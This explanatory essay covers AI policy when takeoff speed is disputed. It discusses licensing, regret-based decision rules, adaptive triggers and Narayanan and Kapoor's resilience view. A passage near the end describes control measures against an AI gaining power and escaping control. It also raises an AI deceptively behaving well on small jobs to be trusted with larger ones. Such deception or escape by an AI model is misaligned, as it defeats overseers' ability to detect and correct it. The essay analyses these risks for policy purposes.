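# AI policies that hold up whether AI takeoff is gradual or abrupt

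## What takeoff speed means and why AI policy depends on it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and the rest of the world changes as a result. Takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. A gradual takeoff lasts many years or decades, long enough for legislatures, courts and companies to see what is happening and respond. An abrupt takeoff lasts months or a few years, which is often less time than a country needs to pass a major law and set up an agency to enforce it. Many proposed AI policies that make sense at one speed do little good, or some harm, at the other.

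Two publications from April 2025 now usually represent the two expectations. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the normal-technology view. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, with people and organisations staying in control of it. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two co-authors, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and superintelligence follows soon after. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen are unsure of the date but think this will more likely than not happen within a decade.

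In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed to use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean "strong AGI", which they describe as something like "humans in the cloud": AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything they can do, faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence is a further step, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the usual notion of superintelligence is coherent. They prefer to ask how much power an AI system has to change its surroundings, since people can limit that power whatever the system's abilities.

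The proposed route from one to the other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. AI already helps its developers write code, but people worry about the point at which it does all or nearly all of the research. *AI 2027* predicts rapid gains from that point. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the loop to run into outside limits, such as a lack of real-world data, though they concede in a note to the Asterisk statement that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

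### When it arrives, and how fast things move afterwards

People often confuse timelines, which are forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, with forecasts of takeoff speed. In the joint statement, Kokotajlo gave 2030 as his median date for strong AGI, Larsen gave 2033 and Lifland gave 2035. These timelines don't specify how long it would take to get from strong AGI to superintelligence, or how long the world would take to feel the effects. Someone could expect strong AGI in 2030 followed by thirty years of adjustment, or no strong AGI until 2060 and then upheaval within a few months.

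Ajeya Cotra, a longtime AI forecasting researcher, thinks this confusion hides most of the remaining disagreement about AI risk. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she suspects that many people who are relaxed about the danger expect AGI very soon but don't expect AI to transform the physical world for a very long time. To draw out their views, she asks them to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. How many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields then make in each calendar year?

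On the fast view, technology advances little at first, because AI is used for some months mainly to improve AI software. Then centuries' worth of technology arrives in months or even days. On the view that specialists call slow, the loop of AI improving AI also needs automated factories and chip plants, so progress accelerates over several years. Cotra thinks most sceptics expect a calendar year to bring roughly a year of progress, or modestly more, which would mean no takeoff at all.

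The two questions are separate but not quite independent. Cotra notes that anyone who expects a slower takeoff will probably also expect it to start later. She adds that forecasters with the very shortest timelines tend to have a weaker form of AGI in mind, so they expect a longer gap between AGI and superintelligence. Some people advocate aiming for both an early start and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay on the thinking behind OpenAI's strategy, collects the arguments for this combination.

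### From the laboratory to the economy

The speed of change also needs to be considered separately for each stage of AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes three stages. A capability first exists when some AI system has it, probably inside the company that built the system, and outsiders may find it hard to confirm. Deployment comes when companies build the capability into widely used products or workflows. Transformation begins when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security on a large scale.

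A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The lag may be shorter than this 69-year gap, since Sarma and colleagues also cite the gap as evidence that a question's framing strongly affects the answer.

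The time between the first stage and the last is mostly taken up by diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms, agencies and daily life. Narayanan and Kapoor break the path into invention (a new method, such as the large language model), innovation (products that use it), adoption (one person's or firm's decision to use a product) and the wider social process of diffusion. Their main precedent is electrification. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their plants around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained their workers.

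The precedent of the dynamo may not fully apply to AI. Software reaches users through the cloud almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own deployment, which a dynamo could not do. But rebuilding a hospital or a tax office around a chatbot takes far more work than signing up for one.

So one can consistently expect very fast gains in capability and slow change in society. Narayanan and Kapoor say their case for slow impact would hold even if progress in AI methods sped up without limit, because they think both benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. If an AI designed a promising drug in an afternoon, doctors would still have to give it to patients and wait to see its effects. The *AI 2027* side disputes that diffusion will be slow, and this is the first of six theses that the AI Futures Project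 attacks in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

Some of those who expect very rapid technological progress agree that institutions will stay slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because it must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. To show what could happen when technology outpaces institutions, they imagine the events of the twentieth century unfolding ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide on his reply to Khrushchev.

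Slow institutions can reduce the risks of AI or add to them, depending on whether AI can do serious damage before its owners deploy it widely. If it cannot, slow diffusion gives society more time to respond. If it can, because a system misbehaves inside the company or a thief copies it, the lack of visible effects outside the laboratory is misleading. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find fast laboratory progress with slow diffusion especially worrying, since outsiders would see little of that progress until the company decided what to release. They therefore want safety and security measures to be tied to capabilities, while labour and education policy can wait for economic effects.

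### Where the slow/fast debate came from

The idea of a runaway loop goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave the abrupt version its nickname, "FOOM", in the 2000s. He worried that one project's AI could improve itself so quickly that its abilities would outrun those of the rest of the world.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, measured takeoff by the clock in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The interval from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts decades or centuries in a slow takeoff, months or years in a moderate one, and minutes to days in a fast one. His model of the process is a fraction:

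rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the chapter, describes the key moment as the "crossover", when much of the effort starts to come from the AI itself. After that, the system contributes more effort as it gets smarter. If the effort is proportional to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, it grows even faster. Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably fall, so he considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely, but he did not rule out a slow one.

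The same fraction can also express his critics' view. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the two cancel out and improvement is steady rather than explosive. A similar idea underlies what Sarma and colleagues call the "persistent bottleneck" position, which holds that diminishing returns, or shortages of hardware and data, could put a decade or more between fully automated AI research and superintelligence.

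Paul Christiano, then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, instead measured takeoff speed by economic growth. By his test, which AI Impacts reproduces, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is growth of just under 3% a year, compared with about 19% for doubling in four years and 100% for doubling in one. Christiano is thus asking whether the world would go through a period of roughly 19% growth before reaching 100%, or jump there directly from 3%.

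Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, expected economic output to double slowly before it doubled quickly. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of any invention is easier to build than the invention itself, so someone will build the worse version first, and a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the economy. Yudkowsky did not accept that faster growth would come first. He thought growth might stay ordinary right up to a catastrophe, in which case neither of the doublings the test measures would occur.

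The labels in this debate can mislead policymakers. Christiano's "slow" takeoff could take only a few years, which is abrupt for a legislature. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which treats the takeoff of capabilities separately from the takeoff of their impact, models progress without sudden jumps. It still forecasts only about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still dangerous. For policy, the smoothness of takeoff matters less than how its length compares with the time institutions need to respond.

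### One licence, two takeoffs

Takeoff speed can greatly affect how well a licence requirement works. Suppose a government forbids companies to release a new AI model above some level of capability until an agency has reviewed it, and the agency needs two years to start operating and six months for each review. These figures are invented, but not unrealistic.

If takeoff lasts twenty years, the agency operates for eighteen of them. It can learn from accidents and correct its own rules, and it may well have to. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a slow takeoff may change the world so much that early policy work is irrelevant by the time it matters. Any one review improves safety only modestly, though, because each model is only somewhat better than the last, and regulators of medicine, aviation or banking get another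 chance to catch problems when somebody puts the model to use.

Each release reaches users half a year late and requires paperwork that large companies can afford more easily than their smaller rivals. As training gets cheaper, the agency also has to police more developers. Defenders of rules for models argue, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports, that such rules put the burden on developers and leave users free to deploy AI as they see fit, which could help diffusion in the long run. That is a fair point about who does the paperwork, but users would still wait an extra half year for each model.

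If takeoff lasts one year and the legislature acts only when it begins, the agency opens a year after takeoff has ended and the licence is useless. If the agency already exists, a single six-month review lasts for half the takeoff. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's tenfold pace, five years of ordinary technological progress would happen in those six months. The review might be the only time anyone outside the company examines the system before it is too powerful to correct, and the cost of the paperwork is trivial by comparison.

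Even then, the licence in this example might come too late. It governs release, and in an abrupt takeoff the dangerous part could happen earlier, while the company uses its own models to build their successors. To be useful in that year, the law would also have to cover training or internal use, but that version is more intrusive and the most burdensome over twenty years.

The same proposal can therefore look prudent to one informed person and foolish to another. Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not expect superintelligence, class licences with nonproliferation, meaning measures that limit who can build or obtain dangerous AI capabilities. They grant that such measures seem appealing, possibly even necessary, to anyone who does expect it. Sarma and colleagues describe wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time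 they believed they had. A legislature faces the same difficulty, since it has to vote on licensing before anyone can tell whether takeoff is gradual or abrupt.

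## How to choose a policy when the odds are disputed

Nobody has records of past AI takeoffs, and informed people disagree so widely about the odds of a gradual or an abrupt one that neither side would accept a calculation that used the other's numbers. If a legislature knew the odds, it could settle the licensing question by having analysts score each policy under both kinds of takeoff, weight the two scores by their odds, and recommend the policy with the best average. Insurers price house fires in roughly this way, using records of a great many houses.

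### Deep uncertainty

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) call this situation deep uncertainty in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND book on planning decades ahead. A decision is deeply uncertain if at least one of three things is unknown or in dispute: the model of how the system works, the odds to put on the unknowns in that model, or the value to place on each possible outcome. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) call these model uncertainty, parameter uncertainty and objective uncertainty.

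The argument over takeoff includes all of these kinds of disagreement. Kokotajlo's group disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the model, since Kokotajlo's group expects automated AI research to speed itself up, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to run into outside limits. Two people who share Bostrom's model could still disagree about how fast recalcitrance rises. Two people who agree on both could still differ over how many months of delay to new medicines they would accept to avoid a small chance of catastrophe.

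Ordinary risk is easier to handle than disputed odds. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025), a review of climate economics, reserves the word "risk" for random events whose probabilities analysts know or can calculate. The warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is different, because it has one true value that nobody knows exactly. Takeoff speed is more like that warming. There will be at most one takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, so nobody can count how often takeoffs are abrupt.

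Lempert and his co-authors accept in principle that one can ask experts for their personal odds, but they think such odds represent people's knowledge poorly when a problem has many unknowns that depend on one another. They prefer to introduce odds late, once the analysis has narrowed the disagreement to a few questions.

### Four decision rules and an invented example

Suppose a government has four options. It can react to harms as they appear, require licences for powerful models, or build standing capacity, meaning auditors, reporting duties and response plans. The fourth option is to build the same capacity and add restrictions that start only on triggers, which are observable events that everyone has accepted in advance as the signal to act. The table scores each option out of 100 under gradual and abrupt takeoff. The scores are invented and show only how the rules work.

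| Policy | Value if gradual | Value if abrupt | Regret if gradual | Regret if abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| React to harms as they appear | 80 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Licensing | 40 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Standing capacity | 75 | 35 | 5 | 25 |
| Standing capacity plus triggered restrictions | 70 | 50 | 10 | 10 |

Write V(a, f) for the value of policy a in future f, and p(f) for the probability of that future. The usual rule is to maximise expected value:

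choose the policy a with the largest sum, over all futures f, of p(f) × V(a, f)

If p is the chance of an abrupt takeoff, the expected values are 80 − 80p for reacting, 40 + 20p for licensing, 75 − 40p for standing capacity and 70 − 20p for the triggered option. Reacting is best when p is below 1/8, standing capacity from 1/8 to 1/4, the triggered option from 1/4 to 3/4, and licensing above 3/4. So even if two senators both do the arithmetic correctly, one who puts the chance at 10% should vote to wait for harms and one who puts it at 90% should vote for licensing.

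The maximin rule needs no odds. It says to look at each policy's worst result and take the policy whose worst result is best:

choose the policy a with the largest value of min V(a, f), where the minimum is over all futures f

The worst results are 0, 40, 35 and 50, so the triggered option ranks first under maximin. The rule is extremely cautious. A fifth policy worth 51 in both futures would rank above the triggered option, even though it would score 19 points lower in a gradual takeoff and only one point higher in an abrupt one.

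Regret is a way to take the lost opportunities into account as well. It is the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best available policy would have achieved there. Lempert and colleagues take the formula from the statistician L. J. Savage:

regret R(a, f) = [the largest V(b, f) among all available policies b] − V(a, f)

The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the example, the largest regrets are 60, 40, 25 and 10, so the triggered option, at 10, wins again. Lempert and colleagues explain this by imagining future people who compare what happened with what their predecessors would have chosen with perfect foresight. A future in which every policy does badly carries little weight under this rule, because there is little to regret. Analysts sometimes divide the regret by the best attainable result, since falling $100 short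 matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1 million.

Ranking policies by average regret under some set of odds gives the same order as ranking them by expected value under those odds, because the best possible result in each future doesn't depend on which policy analysts are scoring. Minimax regret is a different rule only because it uses each policy's largest regret.

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means looking for a policy that is good enough. In this setting the rule is:

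choose the policy a for which V(a, f) is at least t in the most futures, where t is the lowest acceptable value

If t is 45, only the triggered option passes in both futures. If t is 35, three of the four options pass in both, and if t is 60, each option passes in exactly one. The result therefore depends heavily on t, and whoever chooses t has to justify it. Analysts can also base the threshold on regret, by counting the futures in which a policy scores within, say, ten points of the best option in that future.

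Of these rules, satisficing comes closest to what people usually mean by a robust policy, which is one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures even if it isn't the best in any. The triggered option fits that description, since reacting does better in a gradual takeoff and licensing does better in an abrupt one.

### Robust Decision Making, step by step

A small table is enough to compare four policies across two futures, but real decisions involve thousands of possible futures, and the best policy may not be among the first few proposed. Robust Decision Making (RDM) is designed for such cases. Analysts test candidate policies against many futures to find where they fail, then revise them. Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method by studying how the world could grow richer during the twenty-first century without ruining its environment.

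They began by listing the uncertainties that decision-makers cannot control, the policies they can adopt, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect these. A group of RAND experts stood in for the parties to the real debate. Since those parties disagree about what counts as success, the study used four measures of human welfare, which differed in whether they covered only the rich countries or the whole world and whether they gave weight to the environment. Pei and colleagues, who call this first step complex and time-consuming, had a language model draft the initial list and turn it into working code, with people checking and correcting each stage.

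Next, a computer ran every policy through a large and varied set of futures. Each run showed what would happen under certain assumptions, such as how incomes would change under a given policy if growth were fast and pollution hard to cut, so the model did not have to predict anything. Lempert and colleagues advise including a future when in doubt, because analysts can discard a far-fetched one later, but leaving out an important one can ruin the result.

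The team then looked for futures in which 16 fixed policies would fail badly, and found some for every policy. The policies differed in how much they sped up the decline in pollution per unit of output. A mild policy that added one percentage point a year in all countries did well in nearly every future by one of the rich-country measures. But by the measure that covered the whole world and its environment, it failed badly wherever the economy grew faster than pollution per unit of output fell. A crash programme did well in those futures but wasted a lot of money in the ones where the problem would mostly have solved itself.

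The mild policy had, however, done well on all four measures in a more conventional test, which used versions of three scenarios from an established environmental study. A planner who had looked only at those three could have declared the policy robust, but slightly different assumptions about growth and pollution made it fail.

The fourth step was to redesign the policy around its failures. The team replaced the fixed effort with a target, under which governments would do whatever it took to stop emissions rising relative to output. This looked robust at first. The team then had the computer search from 500 random starting points for the future in which the policy would cause the most regret. It found one with very fast growth in which cutting pollution in poorer countries cost about ten times as much as it had historically. In that future, governments that stuck to the target wrecked those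 countries' economies. The policy scored −7 on the worldwide measure, against 6 for the best alternative, a regret of 13.

So the team added a safety valve, under which governments would pursue the target but relax it whenever the yearly cost exceeded 1% of national income. That version had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures, or about 2%. The team also asked the stand-in stakeholders to think up surprises that broke with current trends, and tested the policy against them.

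Only at the end did Lempert and colleagues bring in odds. They found the policy that did best in the 51 bad futures, and asked how likely those futures would have to be before someone should switch to it. Let φ be how many times likelier each bad future is than each good one. A policy's expected regret is then

(2,227 × average regret in the good futures + φ × 51 × average regret in the bad futures) ÷ (2,227 + φ × 51)

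Calculating this for both policies gives the value of φ at which they tie. Decision-makers only need to agree on which side of that value φ falls. In the invented example, the triggered option is best when φ is between 1/4 and 3/4. A legislator who puts the chance of abrupt takeoff at 30% and another who puts it at 70% can therefore vote for the same bill without agreeing on a forecast. Legislators at 10% and 90% will still disagree about the policy, and a more exact forecast would matter to them.

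### Adaptive pathways

The safety valve did better than any fixed policy because it changed with events. Adaptive pathways are a way to plan such changes in advance. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues developed the method in the Netherlands in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Water managers there had reason to want it, because when the Dutch government published new climate scenarios in 2006, planners had to update the strategic plans they had built on the old ones.

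Planners using this method start by asking how high the sea would have to rise before a given dike no longer gave enough protection, instead of the usual question of how high the sea will be in 2050. They call that point the adaptation tipping point, and they need scenarios only to estimate when it might arrive. If scientists revise the scenarios, the estimated date changes but the plan still makes sense.

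A teaching example uses an invented river, the Waas, which is too shallow for ships on about 29 days in an average year. Planners first set a goal, such as keeping that number below seven. For each measure, they work out how dry the climate could become before the measure no longer met the goal. They then arrange the measures into sequences, so that they can switch to another when one stops working. The result looks like a metro map, with lines for the measures and stations where planners can change from one to the next.

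The map helps planners see early which changes would be expensive or impossible. A town that builds houses across a floodplain, for example, will struggle to widen the river there later. The final plan therefore lists the measures to take now, cheap steps that keep later measures possible, what to monitor, and the triggers for starting those later measures. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024) draw on planners' experience with this method in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*.

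A useful trigger must come before the tipping point by at least the time it takes to prepare the next measure and put it into effect. The licensing agency in the earlier example needed two years to start operating, so the trigger for creating it would have to come at least two years before anyone needed a licence. If takeoff lasts one year, the government would have to act before takeoff begins. A government that already employs the auditors and has drafted the rules can wait longer, which is the reason for combining triggers with standing capacity.

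The trigger must also be reliable, with few missed signals and few false alarms. The limits that governments write into their objectives are often poor triggers because they concern rare extremes. Planners can learn little from one severe drought about whether droughts are becoming more common, and by the time a second and third make this clear, it may be too late to build anything.

Unreliable triggers can change the choice of policy. Suppose that failed triggers would cut the value of the fourth option in an abrupt takeoff from 50 to 30, and let q be the chance of failure. The option's average value there is 50 − 20q, and its regret is 10 + 20q. This exceeds 25, the largest regret of plain standing capacity, only when q is above 3/4, so on this calculation the triggers can be worth having even if they fail more often than they work.

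But the calculation relies on a known chance of failure, and people who disagree about takeoff will probably disagree about that chance too. If they refuse to put odds on it, they have to treat "abrupt takeoff with failed triggers" as a third future. The largest regrets are then 60 for reacting, 40 for licensing, 25 for standing capacity and 30 for the triggered option, so minimax regret favours standing capacity. Maximin favours licensing, because its worst result of 40 is now the highest of the four worst results. The only change from the earlier calculation is that the analysts now treat a failed trigger as a separate future instead of a risk with odds.

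### A climate study with 100 futures

As with AI takeoff, early action on climate change may prove unnecessary and late action may prove disastrous. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues applied minimax regret to climate policy in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (July 2026). They created 100 futures by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the economic damage from warming.

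They calculated the best schedule of emission cuts for each future, producing 100 candidate policies. They then ran every policy through every future, 10,000 combinations, and recorded the regret each time. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret brings net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. About 80% of the candidates reach net zero later than that, and 30% reach it only after 2100.

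For comparison, the team gave all 100 futures equal odds and calculated the schedule with the highest expected welfare. That schedule reaches zero nearly thirty years later than the minimax-regret policy, which holds peak warming to an average of 2.2°C across the futures and never more than 2.6°C. Across all the candidates, the average is not much higher, at 2.6°C, but the worst case is 5°C.

The result depends on how much worse it is to emit too much carbon than too little. When emissions under a policy were about 500 billion tonnes of carbon above the ideal, the average regret was about four times as high as when they were 500 billion tonnes below it, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. Most of the extreme regrets came from the 20 of the 100 futures that used one of the five damage estimates, in which warming lowers economic growth year after year and the losses accumulate.

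Rennels and colleagues varied the cost of cutting pollution much less. Both of their cost assumptions come from the same economic model, and differ mainly in whether large-scale removal of carbon from the air becomes possible in 2050 or 2100. They acknowledge this limitation. In one of the worst futures in the RAND study, cutting pollution turned out to be ten times as expensive as expected. Adding a few futures like that to the Rennels analysis might have raised the regret from cutting too fast.

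The result may also depend on which policies are allowed. Rennels and colleagues also picked the candidate with the lowest average regret. It too reaches zero in 2050, which they took as a sign that the near-term result does not depend much on the form of regret used. But minimising average regret over equally weighted futures is the same as maximising expected welfare with equal odds. By the paper's definitions, then, the gap of nearly thirty years between those two policies must arise because the average-regret policy had to be one of the 100 candidates, while the equal-odds policy could follow any schedule. This difference could also explain some of the gap between the minimax-regret policy and the equal-odds policy.

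None of these policies responds to new information either. Each is a fixed schedule, set in 2020s terms, that runs to 2300, and the team leaves learning to future work. The study is a good test of the regret rule on a serious problem, but it stops before the redesign stage, which contributed most to the result in the RAND example.

### Objections, and how defenders reply

Critics of minimax regret point out that adding an option can change the winner even when nobody would choose the new option. For example, assume again that the triggers work perfectly, and add a complete halt to frontier AI development, worth 0 in a gradual takeoff and 100 in an abrupt one. The best result in an abrupt takeoff is now 100, so every other policy's regret in that case rises. The largest regrets become 100 for reacting, 40 for licensing, 65 for standing capacity, 50 for the triggered option and 80 for the halt.

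Minimax regret now favours licensing, but licensing never has the highest expected value, whatever the probability p of an abrupt takeoff. The triggered option beats it whenever p is below 3/4, and the halt beats it whenever p is above 1/2. A government could also do better than licensing by choosing between those two options at random. With a 60% chance of the triggered option and a 40% chance of the halt, it would average 42 in a gradual takeoff and 70 in an abrupt one, against 40 and 60 for licensing.

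Lempert and colleagues accept that judgements of robustness depend on the available alternatives, so they keep looking for better ones. Here, the high regrets are a reason to ask whether the halt could wait for a trigger. If such a policy scored 65 and 80, its largest regret would be 20, and it would replace licensing as the winner. Analysts can also avoid the dependence on alternatives by judging policies against a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 45, the original triggered option is still the only one of the five that passes in both futures. People can still dispute where to set the threshold, but they can't change a policy's result by proposing another policy.

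The list of futures is open to the same kind of manipulation. Advocates of strict rules can add a future in which weak rules lead to disaster, and opponents can add one in which strict rules ruin the economy. RDM analysts deal with this by examining the futures that decide the result. In the worst case for the safety-valve policy, for example, the leaders of poor countries cared nothing for their people's health and let pollution cause waves of epidemics. Lempert and colleagues expected participants in a real exercise to reject or rewrite this future.

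That approach is sensible, but it brings back a judgement about likelihood. Striking a future off the list treats its probability as zero, while keeping it under minimax regret lets it count as much as any other. Equal odds are no more neutral, because they depend on how analysts divide up the futures. If they list one gradual future and one abrupt future, the chance of abrupt takeoff is 1/2. If they split the abrupt future in two according to whether the triggers work, the chance rises to 2/3 without any new evidence.

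A more basic complaint is that minimax regret throws away information by ignoring the odds. Suppose strong evidence showed that the chance of abrupt takeoff was only 1%. Reacting to harms would then have an expected value of 79.2. With the halt on the list, minimax regret would still favour licensing, which would have an expected value of 40.2, about half as much. Savage himself noted that the rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters, that it gives one person's view as much weight as a view held by thousands, and that participants can manipulate the result by misreporting their beliefs.

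Lempert and colleagues reply that in RDM, people use regret to find weak points, discuss them and improve the policy, rather than letting the rule choose for them. The analysis ends by stating explicitly in which futures the chosen policy would do badly. Analysts can use reliable odds where they exist, and otherwise try a range of odds and report how far these would have to shift before the recommendation changed. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, adds that insisting on good predictions before acting can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

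Robustness will not suit everyone, as its defenders admit. An entrepreneur who wants to become very rich, or a leader who finds the present order intolerable, may care most about the few futures with enormous gains. Some people hope AI will bring such gains. Lempert and colleagues argue that robustness is a good test for most people who make long-term public policy, because they want to exploit opportunities but also care considerably about avoiding disasters.

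Considering the odds at the end also solves the problem with the halt. Among all five options, the triggered option has the highest expected value when the chance of abrupt takeoff is between 25% and about 58% (7/12), and the halt has the highest above that. Legislators whose estimates fall between 25% and 58% could therefore support the same policy. If one legislator's estimate were 50% and another's were 65%, they would favor different policies and would have good reason to spend their time on the evidence about takeoff speed.

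## The view that AI is a normal technology and resilience comes first

Narayanan and Kapoor would not ask legislators to estimate the odds of an abrupt takeoff. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and that the forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They think resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm, adapt and recover, meets this standard and that most attempts to limit who can have powerful AI do not.

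They aren't sceptical of the technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) compared AI in scale to the Industrial Revolution.

### Many places to intervene

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the long path from invention to diffusion also gives people many opportunities to make AI safer. If a regulator misses a problem at one step, a hospital or a court may still catch it at another. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry less than many AI safety researchers do about how fast capabilities improve.

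The health-software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed very accurate in the company's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. Hospitals have already learned to be careful, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

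Narayanan and Kapoor reason similarly about the risk that an AI system will become more capable, use its abilities to gain power, and escape human control. They think limiting a system's power is easier than giving it the right goals. People who expect superintelligence tend to concentrate on the goals because they think nobody could keep such a system from gaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company can restrict a system to the files and tools its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it at a safety threshold. They also expect companies to try a system on small jobs before trusting it with large ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible robbed a shop, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

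This is a good answer to the fear of an AI that blunders, but a weaker one to the fear of an AI that behaves well on small jobs in order to get large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch it. They class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, by which they mean that research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The astronomers had seven years to take measurements, but in an abrupt takeoff researchers might have only months, and the system they were studying might meanwhile be helping to build its successor.

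### What resilience includes

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust forecasts, so they want governments to make gathering better evidence a policy goal in itself. They would fund research on how criminals actually use AI, because the AI Incident Database relies on news reports and misses what journalists don't cover. They also want governments to monitor AI's uses and failures, by law if necessary, and to tell researchers which kinds of evidence would be useful. They would judge other policies partly by how much people could learn from them. Open-weight models have an advantage here because outside researchers can study them, though the use of proprietary models may be easier to monitor.

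Resilience means acting before harm occurs so that it does less damage. Narayanan and Kapoor list several kinds of "no regret" measures that they think would help whatever AI turns out to be, including protecting democratic institutions such as the free press, building up technical expertise in government, and setting up early warning systems. They separate these from competition, open-weight models and a variety of regulators, which would help if AI is a normal technology but, they admit, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still cautiously recommend this second group of measures while governments improve their readiness to change course.

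That recommendation fits poorly with their own test of robustness. They reject nonproliferation, which might help to contain a superintelligence but do harm otherwise, yet they accept open-weight models, which might help if AI is normal but do harm otherwise. They treat the two differently to protect freedom. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject, so whoever wants a restriction has to justify it. Many people will agree, but this is a value judgement, and someone who gives more weight to catastrophe could apply the same test and reject open models instead.

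It may also be hard to change course. A government can undo some policies, for example by merging two regulators, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse. Confining powerful AI to a few companies, for example, would give those companies more power, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI to exploit or oppress others than about AI acting on its own. It would also leave many products dependent on the same few models and exposed to the same flaws, as Windows computers were when worms spread through them in the 2000s. Safety research would suffer too, because only the companies' own staff would have deep access to the best models.

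Nonproliferation also relies on a single chokepoint. It works only while nobody outside the approved group can obtain the technology, and a theft of model weights or a much cheaper way to train models could quickly end that. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to a dam. If society has neglected its other defences, the damage will be greater when nonproliferation fails.

In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they set out three marks of an "extraordinary" government intervention. It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of expected harms that no one has yet demonstrated. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order. An intervention can be extraordinary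 without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

The licence described earlier is precautionary, and it burdens companies for what their customers might do. If a president imposed it by decree, it would also bypass the normal process of government. Kapoor and Narayanan consider some other measures much milder. They put voluntary pre-release testing fairly low on the scale and call chip export controls modest.

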